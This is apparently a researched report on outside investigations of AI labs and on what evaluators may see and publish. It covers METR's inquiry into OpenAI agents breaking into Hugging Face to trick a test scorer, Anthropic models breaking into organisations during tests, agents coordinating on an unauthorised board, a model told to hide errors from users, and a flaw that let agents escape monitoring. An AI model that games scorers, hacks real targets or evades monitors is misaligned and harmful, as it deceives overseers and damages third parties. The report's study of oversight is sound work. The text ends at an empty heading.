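METR found that about 1,200 agents used the message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI meant them to work separately. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were probably all GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator that tested only released models would have missed the model mainly responsible.

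The agents generally knew that the attack was outside their task. Forlini (2026), who covered the two reports for Fortune in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, criticised OpenAI for leaving out the exact instructions it had given the agents. METR partly fills this gap by reporting that the instructions clearly told each agent to use only the specified weakness and warned that it would fail if it used another approach. Some agents expressed ethical doubts, and one refused to take part, but METR found that such doubts rarely made much difference. It searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which alerted anyone.

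OpenAI asked METR to also examine whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the behaviour. Finding that it had would put some of the blame on the test, but the evidence for this is strong. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets are impossible to break into through the specified weakness, and METR found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

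METR and OpenAI gave different explanations of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions and were "hyperfocused on finding a solution". METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the flags before the attack began, but believed that ExploitGym's automated scorer would also check whether they had obtained the flags in the intended way. According to METR, the agents attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

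METR classified about 60% of the agents as mainly trying to understand the scorer or get access to it, and roughly 30% as mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. It says the two motives were often hard to separate. Some agents had no clear plan and just looked for anything useful.

In its August account, published the same day as METR's report, OpenAI still calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident. Later in the account, however, it says many agents were still attacking days after finding the correct flag because of what they believed about the scorer. The two organisations therefore agree on most of the facts, and METR's explanation fits those facts better. OpenAI also confirms that its version of the scorer never made the check that worried the agents, so the attack could not have improved their results.

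Stealing answers is a familiar kind of cheating, but breaking into another company to learn how to deceive a scorer suggests a greater willingness to interfere with oversight. Developers use automated judges to train and monitor models as well as to mark tests. Even so, METR's account gives little evidence that the agents had a wider plan against people. They were trying to pass a test, and METR found only rare and weak reasoning about avoiding detection by humans.

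The agreement between the two accounts is less reassuring because the investigations were not fully independent. METR interviewed nine OpenAI researchers, and OpenAI says in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that METR's assessment informed its own analysis. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and its task did not include checking OpenAI's claims. The accounts also conflict on some details. METR reports that one agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI reports 14.

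Hugging Face provides a better independent check on the attack itself. It detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. It later published a technical account that, according to Forlini, contains more evidence from its systems than OpenAI's does. METR's transcripts match Hugging Face's account of when the agents lost access. However, Hugging Face's records cannot confirm what the agents were thinking, so readers depend on transcripts that OpenAI controls for that.

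### What the investigators could not examine

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the material METR reviewed came from the last week of that period. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. METR's task did not cover those events, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or OpenAI's response to the incident.

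These omissions matter for judging OpenAI as well as its models. OpenAI says that one of its teams noticed message board activity and unauthorised internet access in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know about the board or understand its significance. So far the public has only OpenAI's explanation, but an outside investigator could have asked who received the earlier warning and why it went no further.

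METR also did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI reports that complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced them. This explanation is plausible and unflattering to OpenAI, but METR could not test it because OpenAI had deactivated the model after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use the model either.

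The investigators did much of their analysis with AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive. METR did not catch Sol lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

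A second review of the transcripts using another developer's model would have been useful. That model might have made similar mistakes, but it would have had less in common with the agents under investigation. OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model process its private transcripts, though the investigators could perhaps have avoided this by running an open-weight model on OpenAI's own computers.

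OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report except the scope and terms of the investigation. It allowed METR to quote at most 30 passages from the agents' raw chains of thought, although METR's private report contained over 100. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked them as paraphrases. METR also noted that OpenAI had removed some information about how the main model was trained and used. METR says that, except where the report indicates otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

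Beyond the redactions, METR edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after receiving OpenAI's comments. It also knew that a damaging report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and says this affected its judgement while drafting and editing. METR stands by its substantive conclusions, but readers can reasonably give more weight to its counts and quotations than to its praise for OpenAI's openness, because a wish to preserve the relationship would affect the praise most.

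METR called the investigation an excellent precedent. When the report appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one commenter strongly criticised OpenAI's restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes in the United States, and suggested that the law might have to require it after serious incidents. Both views are defensible, since OpenAI gave the investigators much more than it had first planned but could have refused to invite them back.

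### The inquiry into Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company searched the records of its own hacking tests and found that its models had broken into three organisations. According to CyberScoop, two of the three had not detected the intrusions until Anthropic contacted them. If Anthropic had not searched, or had kept the results to itself, outsiders might have had nothing to investigate.

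Anthropic described the incidents as failures of its test set-up and oversight, and said the models had been operating as intended. This is plausible, because the models had been told they had no internet access, but it is also convenient for a company that sells the models. CyberScoop reports that the newest of the three models stopped when it concluded that its target was real. An independent investigator would want to know whether the other two had similar evidence and carried on anyway.

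Anthropic said in July that it was working with METR on an independent review and planned to release a redacted transcript. METR appears to have published no findings from it by early November 2026, and its list of risk assessments did not include the review as of 23 October. METR published a report on AI's contribution to Anthropic's research on 5 November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes it as separate from METR's inquiry into the hacking incidents.

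The delay alone is not evidence that anything is wrong. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, in its July proposals for investigating such incidents, said a full investigation could take weeks or months. METR's later agreement to publish without an Anthropic veto also covers incidents, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic also announced the review publicly, so people would notice if it never appeared, whereas a company could leave the Frontier Risk Report without the public noticing.

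### How planned tests and investigations differ

A planned test is much better than an incident investigation for measuring how often a model misbehaves in a given situation. The evaluator decides beforehand what counts as misbehaviour, runs the test many times and can change one detail to see what difference it makes. For example, UK AISI added an explicit rule to its instructions for GPT-6 Astra, and the number of attacks fell sharply. METR could not try different instructions on the model behind the Hugging Face attack, so it could describe the agents' reasoning but not test which changes would have stopped them.

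An investigation is better than a test for finding behaviour that nobody expected. METR found agents forming teams, assigning work to each other and risking their own results to gather information for the group. Evaluators would probably not have designed a test for all of this. An investigation can also prove that a model did something to a real target, which removes the objection that it would behave differently outside a simulation.

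The Hugging Face figures show why investigations are poor at establishing rates. Over 90% of the agents active on the message board at the height of the attack took part in it, as did about 58% of all agents that ever used the board. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If it launched 20,000, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of the total. All three percentages are accurate, but none gives the chance that a similar agent would attack somebody in another setting.

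The agents also influenced each other. Many joined after reading messages from others, so the 700 attackers are not 700 independent pieces of evidence about the model's character. A few agents unusually prone to breaking rules could have drawn in many that would not have started an attack themselves. To test this, a researcher would have to run the model with and without messages from other agents and compare the results.

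According to The Decoder, METR proposed in July that investigators ask whether an agent would do something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training runs had reinforced its behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. To answer these questions, investigators would need to plan and run tests that build on what they found in the records. Such tests are still possible for the model behind the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI encrypted the model after the incident and did not say that it had deleted it.

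## METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic and its redactions

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the fullest case so far of an evaluator drawing public conclusions from private evidence. It assesses how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not misalignment, but it raises the same problem for readers because METR saw a great deal of private material and Anthropic then cut most of the important evidence from the public version.

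A developer whose models help to build better models could reach dangerous capabilities suddenly. In its May review, METR objected that Anthropic considered only full automation of research and overlooked the risk from a large speed-up short of that. In its November assessment, METR tried to measure such a speed-up.

### What METR examined

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people. They took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated, how much of the acceleration was due to AI, and whether any bottleneck would stop it from going further.

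According to METR's summary, which Zvi reproduces in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on Anthropic's training efficiency over time and its computation use. It also saw headcounts, code output, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR interviewed key staff about 15 times, within an agreed scope that excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to provide relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

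Two Anthropic researchers met METR's team frequently, collected data for it and did some of the analysis. METR believed these two researchers knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring this kind of acceleration. Their help probably saved METR from basic misunderstandings, but it also means METR depended on the company for more than access.

METR did not test the unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to them, so it relied on the scores Anthropic gave it.

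METR also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety work, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic withdrew this check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed this change. It also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to one member of the team, who declined, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

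### How much faster Anthropic is moving

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the earlier pace, the past year's progress would have taken about two years.

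METR's figure is higher than the acceleration of 1.7 times that Anthropic had already reported in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model because it includes newer unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. METR could place such models on the same timeline as released ones by using the date when most employees got access to them.

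The confidence interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is. Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. When METR changed its assumption about the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

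A ratio like this also depends as much on the old rate as on the new one. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9. If the earlier period was unusually slow and the normal rate was 13 points a year, the ratio would be about 1.5 for the same recent progress. METR lists a slow early period as one reason it may have overestimated the acceleration. Another is that AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to verify. METR may also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently and AI is taking over more of the research.

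Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This judgement is subjective and rests partly on evidence the public cannot see.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it by October 2026, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. The cause matters because an acceleration that comes from AI could compound, as each better model speeds up work on the next.

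Much of the evidence about the cause came from what Anthropic staff told METR. Brinsa describes one researcher who said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they tried many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI, so the 80% figure is much less certain than the 1.9 figure.

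Employees estimated that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive at their own work, the most dramatic figure in the assessment. According to The Indian Express, this was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier when using Mythos 5. The estimates came from emoji votes in informal polls on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

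Even an accurate answer would not show how fast the company's models were improving. An employee who can set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the results. METR also heard that AI was mainly helping people with research and was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though staff saw early signs that it might soon.

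### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the version METR published. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR says Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions.

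The public version includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny reports that METR could not discuss key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also redacted the detailed description of the data METR had seen, leaving only a summary. Some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing what they covered.

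The main kinds of evidence compare as follows:

| Subject | What METR saw | What the public version gives |
|---|---|---|
| Model performance | Benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks | The growth rate, its uncertainty and alternative estimates |
| Algorithmic progress | Historical data on the efficiency of training | No estimates |
| Training compute | Figures for many areas of training | The conclusion that faster growth did not cause the acceleration |
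| Bottlenecks | Internal data and analysis | The conclusion that METR saw no significant ones for the next 12 months, without the details |
| Future models | Forecasts of a future model's results | No forecasts |
| Staff experience | About 15 interviews, plus internal surveys | Average poll answers and some remarks from interviews |

The redacted estimates of algorithmic progress are probably a serious loss for readers. Algorithmic progress means getting the same performance from less computation. If training compute was not growing faster, better algorithms are one of the most likely sources of the extra progress. Readers can see that scores rose faster and that staff were using AI heavily, but not how much the algorithms that connect the two had improved.

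### What a reader can check

Outsiders can partly check the benchmark result by testing Anthropic's released models and looking for an acceleration. Zvi says that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump when Mythos arrived and no other change in the rate of progress, but that the internal models rule this out. Brinsa describes METR's finding more cautiously, saying that the unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible than a one-off jump. In both accounts, the choice between the two explanations depends on models that outsiders cannot test. If Anthropic releases any of these models, other researchers could compare the private scores with their own.

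The poll result is easier to assess because METR explained how Anthropic collected the answers, although outsiders cannot recount the votes. The explanation lets readers see why the answers deserve little weight, and the assessment depends little on them.

Readers have to take METR's finding about bottlenecks almost entirely on trust. METR saw no significant limit on algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Readers learn METR's conclusion and its level of confidence, but not the evidence for either. This may be the most important finding for judging future risk, and outsiders would find it very hard to detect an error in it.

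Zvi reads the redactions as a sign that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. This goes somewhat further than METR does, which says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit the evidence together.

The METR team's change of view gives some indirect reason to think the redacted evidence was persuasive. METR considered a marked acceleration surprising in principle, since research usually gets harder as the easy improvements run out, and Zvi says its team had not expected one. Most of the team now thinks one has happened. A finding is more convincing when the evaluator did not expect it, but readers cannot tell how much of the change came from the redacted evidence and how much from the published trend.

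METR says the report does not achieve evidence transparency and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal, given the stakes.

### The public and private versions of the August report

On the same day, METR published a companion review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

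In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Benzinga (2026) reported at the time that the company had become less confident in this assessment because models did so well on its most concrete tests that they could no longer measure further improvement.

The private version's central estimate was just below two, according to Brinsa. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

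KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The public statement was compatible with the private estimate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But someone who read only the public version would reasonably have thought the company was further from doubling its pace than it was. An intermediary was useful here because only someone who had read both versions could have pointed out the difference. Although Anthropic had the right to redact the private figures, it allowed METR to publish this criticism.

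Ajeya Cotra has since gone further than the companion review. Zvi quotes her as saying that, based on her reading of the November assessment and Anthropic's safety policy, the company seems to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". She works at METR, so this is not an independent second opinion.

The review was also late. It covered models from mid-July, and Anthropic had finished training Model 3 and Model 4 by the time the review appeared in November. Brinsa argues that if each model helps build its successor, oversight has to happen between an internal advance and its public disclosure. A correct warning is much less useful if the developer has already trained two more models by the time anyone outside hears it.

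### Anthropic's defence of the redactions

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions on the day of publication. In his statement, quoted in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check.

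He gave two reasons. The details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right call, but said it was still assessing the pros and cons.

The roadmap argument is a reasonable case for withholding specific methods. If Anthropic has found a much more efficient way to train models, describing it would help competitors copy it. The argument is weaker for summary figures. Competitors cannot learn how to improve algorithmic efficiency from an estimate of how much it has improved, though they might infer that the effort is worthwhile. Because commercial interest and safety are both reasons to cut the same passages, readers cannot tell which redactions Anthropic would have made for safety alone.

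Zvi would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts that there would have been no report without them. He endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should ask for the full report. This would avoid much of the roadmap objection, because legislators do not train competing models. They could also ask other experts whether METR had interpreted the evidence sensibly. The full report could still leak, however, and if a committee read it in private, the public would have to rely on one more intermediary.

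McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its rate of progress "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against its scaling policy. That analysis could make some of the missing evidence public, but it would not replace METR's judgement of that evidence, since Anthropic would again decide what to include.

Anthropic may have had a financial reason to agree with METR, which makes its agreement weaker support for the findings. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that the company planned to sell shares to the public later in November. Faster progress alarms people who worry about losing control of AI, but it may well appeal to investors. Anthropic therefore had less reason to dispute a finding of faster progress than a finding that one of its models was deceiving its staff.

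According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It still criticised the redactions in this assessment in the opening paragraphs of its report, which is some evidence that this concern did not silence it.

### How far the example applies to misalignment

For misalignment claims, the most useful part of the arrangement is METR's right to state its conclusions and disclose that evidence was missing. An evaluator with the same rights could report that an internal model had sabotaged its developer's work, even if the developer removed every transcript. Readers could not examine the finding, but they would know it existed and could press for more information. A developer with a veto over publication could keep the finding from them entirely.

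McCandlish's main safety argument would justify fewer redactions in such a case. A competitor could not learn how to train models faster from a transcript of a model lying to a user, or from the number of times it lied. The argument is stronger for redacting the training environments behind the behaviour, but a developer would need another reason to redact most of the evidence for a misalignment finding.

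Equally heavy redactions would also do more damage in an assessment of hidden goals. The speed of Anthropic's progress leaves public evidence, because the company keeps releasing models that anyone can test. A hidden goal in a model that is never released may leave no such evidence, and readers would then have nothing to compare with the evaluator's account.

METR's method would need to change as well. Records and interviews can be enough to estimate how fast scores are rising, but not to establish why a model misbehaved. Relying on the developer's staff to collect the data would also be a bigger weakness, because a few missing transcripts could hide the whole problem.

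The October review of the same report's misalignment section had no redactions, but Jurkovic and colleagues had far less private evidence for Anthropic to remove. The lack of redactions therefore does not indicate that readers were better informed about misalignment than about the speed of research.

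## What evaluators may see and publish under their agreements

An evaluator that examines private material normally first signs an agreement setting which models and records it can see, which employees it can question and how much it can publish. METR, for example, had accepted terms that allowed Anthropic to cut most of the important evidence from METR's November assessment. Readers who know these terms can better judge what it means when an evaluator leaves something out.

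METR's earliest work with developers gave the public little assurance. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR studied GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, and that nobody should regard this work as an audit or meaningful oversight. The terms of such agreements have since improved, but unevenly.

### What the companies promised

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access", and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

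Evaluators published their own minimum conditions that month in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, they also argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

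The companies were less generous in contract negotiations. As of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control, two people familiar with the talks said in a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. The companies worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was for employees to watch evaluators work, and another would have stopped evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

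The second proposal could be very harmful because few capable evaluators exist. If each worked for only one developer at a time, none could compare several companies over the same period, which METR did in its Frontier Risk Report. A narrower rule could keep individual staff from moving between developers while letting their organisation work with more than one.

Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

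The account of the talks comes from unnamed people, who may have had an interest in pressuring the companies. But Reuters also saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Anthropic's reply confirms part of the story, since a right to approve a new evaluator's report is a form of editorial control.

OpenAI's reply is inconsistent with one of its own recent agreements. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI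 could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no right to disclose that it had done so. They said they expected more openness in future work.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October, Anthropic announced three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, but they can publicly challenge the redactions. Those in the top tier have access comparable to an employee's and publication rights similar to those of the middle tier.

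METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier. Its team of six can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without a veto. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it considers a redaction excessive.

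METR began work on its November assessment before Anthropic announced these terms, and Anthropic could redact anything in it that was not public. The assessment is therefore a poor test of the new rules, though it suggests a problem that could persist under them. Clubic reports that Anthropic counts details of training and computing power as trade secrets. Even a narrowly defined redaction category could remove the evidence readers most need if it covered those details.

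METR still cannot see the model's architecture. This could matter for a misalignment claim because the architecture affects how much a model can reason without writing anything down. METR asked about this in its 2025 assurance checklist and would probably have to rely on Anthropic's word again. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

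SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier. NDTV reports that SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic says it will then consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish.

A developer can reasonably start cautiously with an evaluator it does not know. But Anthropic could prevent misunderstandings and leaks with the right to comment on a report and redact specific secrets. The power to approve the report also lets Anthropic block conclusions it dislikes, so if SecureBio publishes a favourable review, readers will not know whether Anthropic would have approved an unfavourable one.

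Even METR does not always work under the top tier's terms. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic could review and edit the summary of METR's pre-release test of Claude Opus 5.5, and that METR approved the final text. Readers therefore need to check the terms of each publication as well as the name of the evaluator.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, evaluators can receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. This access is deep by past standards but limited to each evaluator's assigned subject.

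METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. It can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run, and set its own priorities within it. This access should let METR count how often a behaviour occurred and run new experiments on the checkpoints. The agreed scope excludes other training runs. METR had proposed a much broader survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is smaller. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on the two sides agreeing on its scope.

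Transluce, a non-profit, will spend about six weeks examining the quality and coverage of the alignment tests OpenAI runs late in training. However, Zvi reports that Transluce cannot share results about internal-only models with the public. Transluce might therefore find that OpenAI's tests miss a serious problem in such a model and be unable to tell the public. The two organisations hope to work together for about eight more weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results influence decisions to release a model.

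Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. Zvi thinks this looks much like contract work. That does not make it less useful for finding problems, but it should not count as an independent check on OpenAI.

Apollo's assessment is the closest to a direct test of misalignment claims. Six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. They will examine four claims, each of which needs different evidence:

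| Claim | What could prove it wrong |
|---|---|
| Training did not incentivise subversion | Rewards that favoured subversive behaviour |
| Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion | A better test that does elicit it |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | A single attempt in the company's records |
| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Subversion that leaves no readable sign in the chain of thought |

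The claim about training is the easiest to check with the promised material. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will receive data from reinforcement learning runs, including the available reasoning and the rewards, and can query intermediate checkpoints. There is already reason to doubt that training is free of such behaviour, because OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, while in training, left instructions for future versions to hide errors from users.

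The claim about internal use is much harder to establish. OpenAI has promised Apollo access to its monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, but an attempt that the monitors missed would appear only in records they did not flag. METR and Redwood's test shows that this could happen, because the exploit they found could have hidden hundreds of actions. OpenAI says it has since patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, though the evaluators had not verified this. A patch also would not reveal what the monitors may have missed earlier.

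OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold or redact material just because it is unfavourable. This is a good rule, but outsiders will find it hard to enforce because unfavourable evidence about a model will often also contain trade secrets.

### The main terms side by side

The three arrangements below differ most in how far the evaluator can go beyond what the developer chose to show it.

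| Term | METR's top-tier access at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR and Redwood's monitoring test at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Broad internal access, with a few categories excluded | Material relevant to four claims, for specified models and periods | Internal code and documentation on the monitoring system |
| Staff | Employees encouraged to share information | Employees approved by OpenAI | Some technical staff |
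| Publication | No veto | Independent conclusions, with limits on the evidence | Broad summary only |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions | Sensitive information |
| Disclosing redactions | Can publicly dispute them | Can explain how they affect the conclusions | No right to disclose them |

METR published its own principles on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. It proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on their access. Both companies' newest terms do well on this last point. Even Apollo, which has narrower access, can list the questions it could not assess.

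OpenAI's terms give Apollo far too little freedom to interview employees. Apollo can suggest employees to talk to, but OpenAI chooses them. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That makes interviews much less private, and an employee with something awkward to report may never approach Apollo.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

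OpenAI's programme has some value. The company showed Apollo its training rewards and METR the records of its largest run, though no law required it to. But the programme does not provide the employee-like access that Altman promised. Zvi also points out that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, whereas METR can report on Anthropic's practices.

### When an employee tells an evaluator something

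Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless it can establish that information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

In METR's 2025 reviews, companies attested to facts that METR could not check. Here, Apollo may need the company's confirmation before making a fact public, even if it has already heard that fact from someone who knows it.

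A good argument for the rule is that an employee may misremember an event or repeat gossip, and a published accusation is hard to take back. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the company dropped a training run after a model tried to disable its monitor. If Apollo finds the run in the records, that is stronger evidence than the engineer's word alone, and nobody needs to identify the engineer.

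Apollo has difficulty confirming an event that nobody recorded in a document it can see. Messages that colleagues sent each other at the time would be the obvious place to look, but Apollo cannot read Slack, so it has to ask OpenAI to confirm something that may embarrass the company.

A refusal to confirm the story would be hard to interpret, because an honest company has to refuse if the story is false and a company with something to hide would refuse if it is true. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the story has a 50% chance of being true, and that OpenAI would confirm a true story half the time and a false one never. Of 100 such stories, OpenAI would confirm 25 and refuse to confirm 75, of which 25 would be true. A refusal would therefore lower the chance that the story is true from 50% to one in three.

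One improvement would be to require OpenAI to confirm the statement, formally deny it or decline to answer. A denial would commit the company to a position that a document or a former employee could later contradict. Declining to answer would be more suspicious than it is now, because a company that knew the statement was false could deny it. Apollo would also need to publish the question, or readers would not know what OpenAI had refused to confirm.

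### The dismissals at OpenAI

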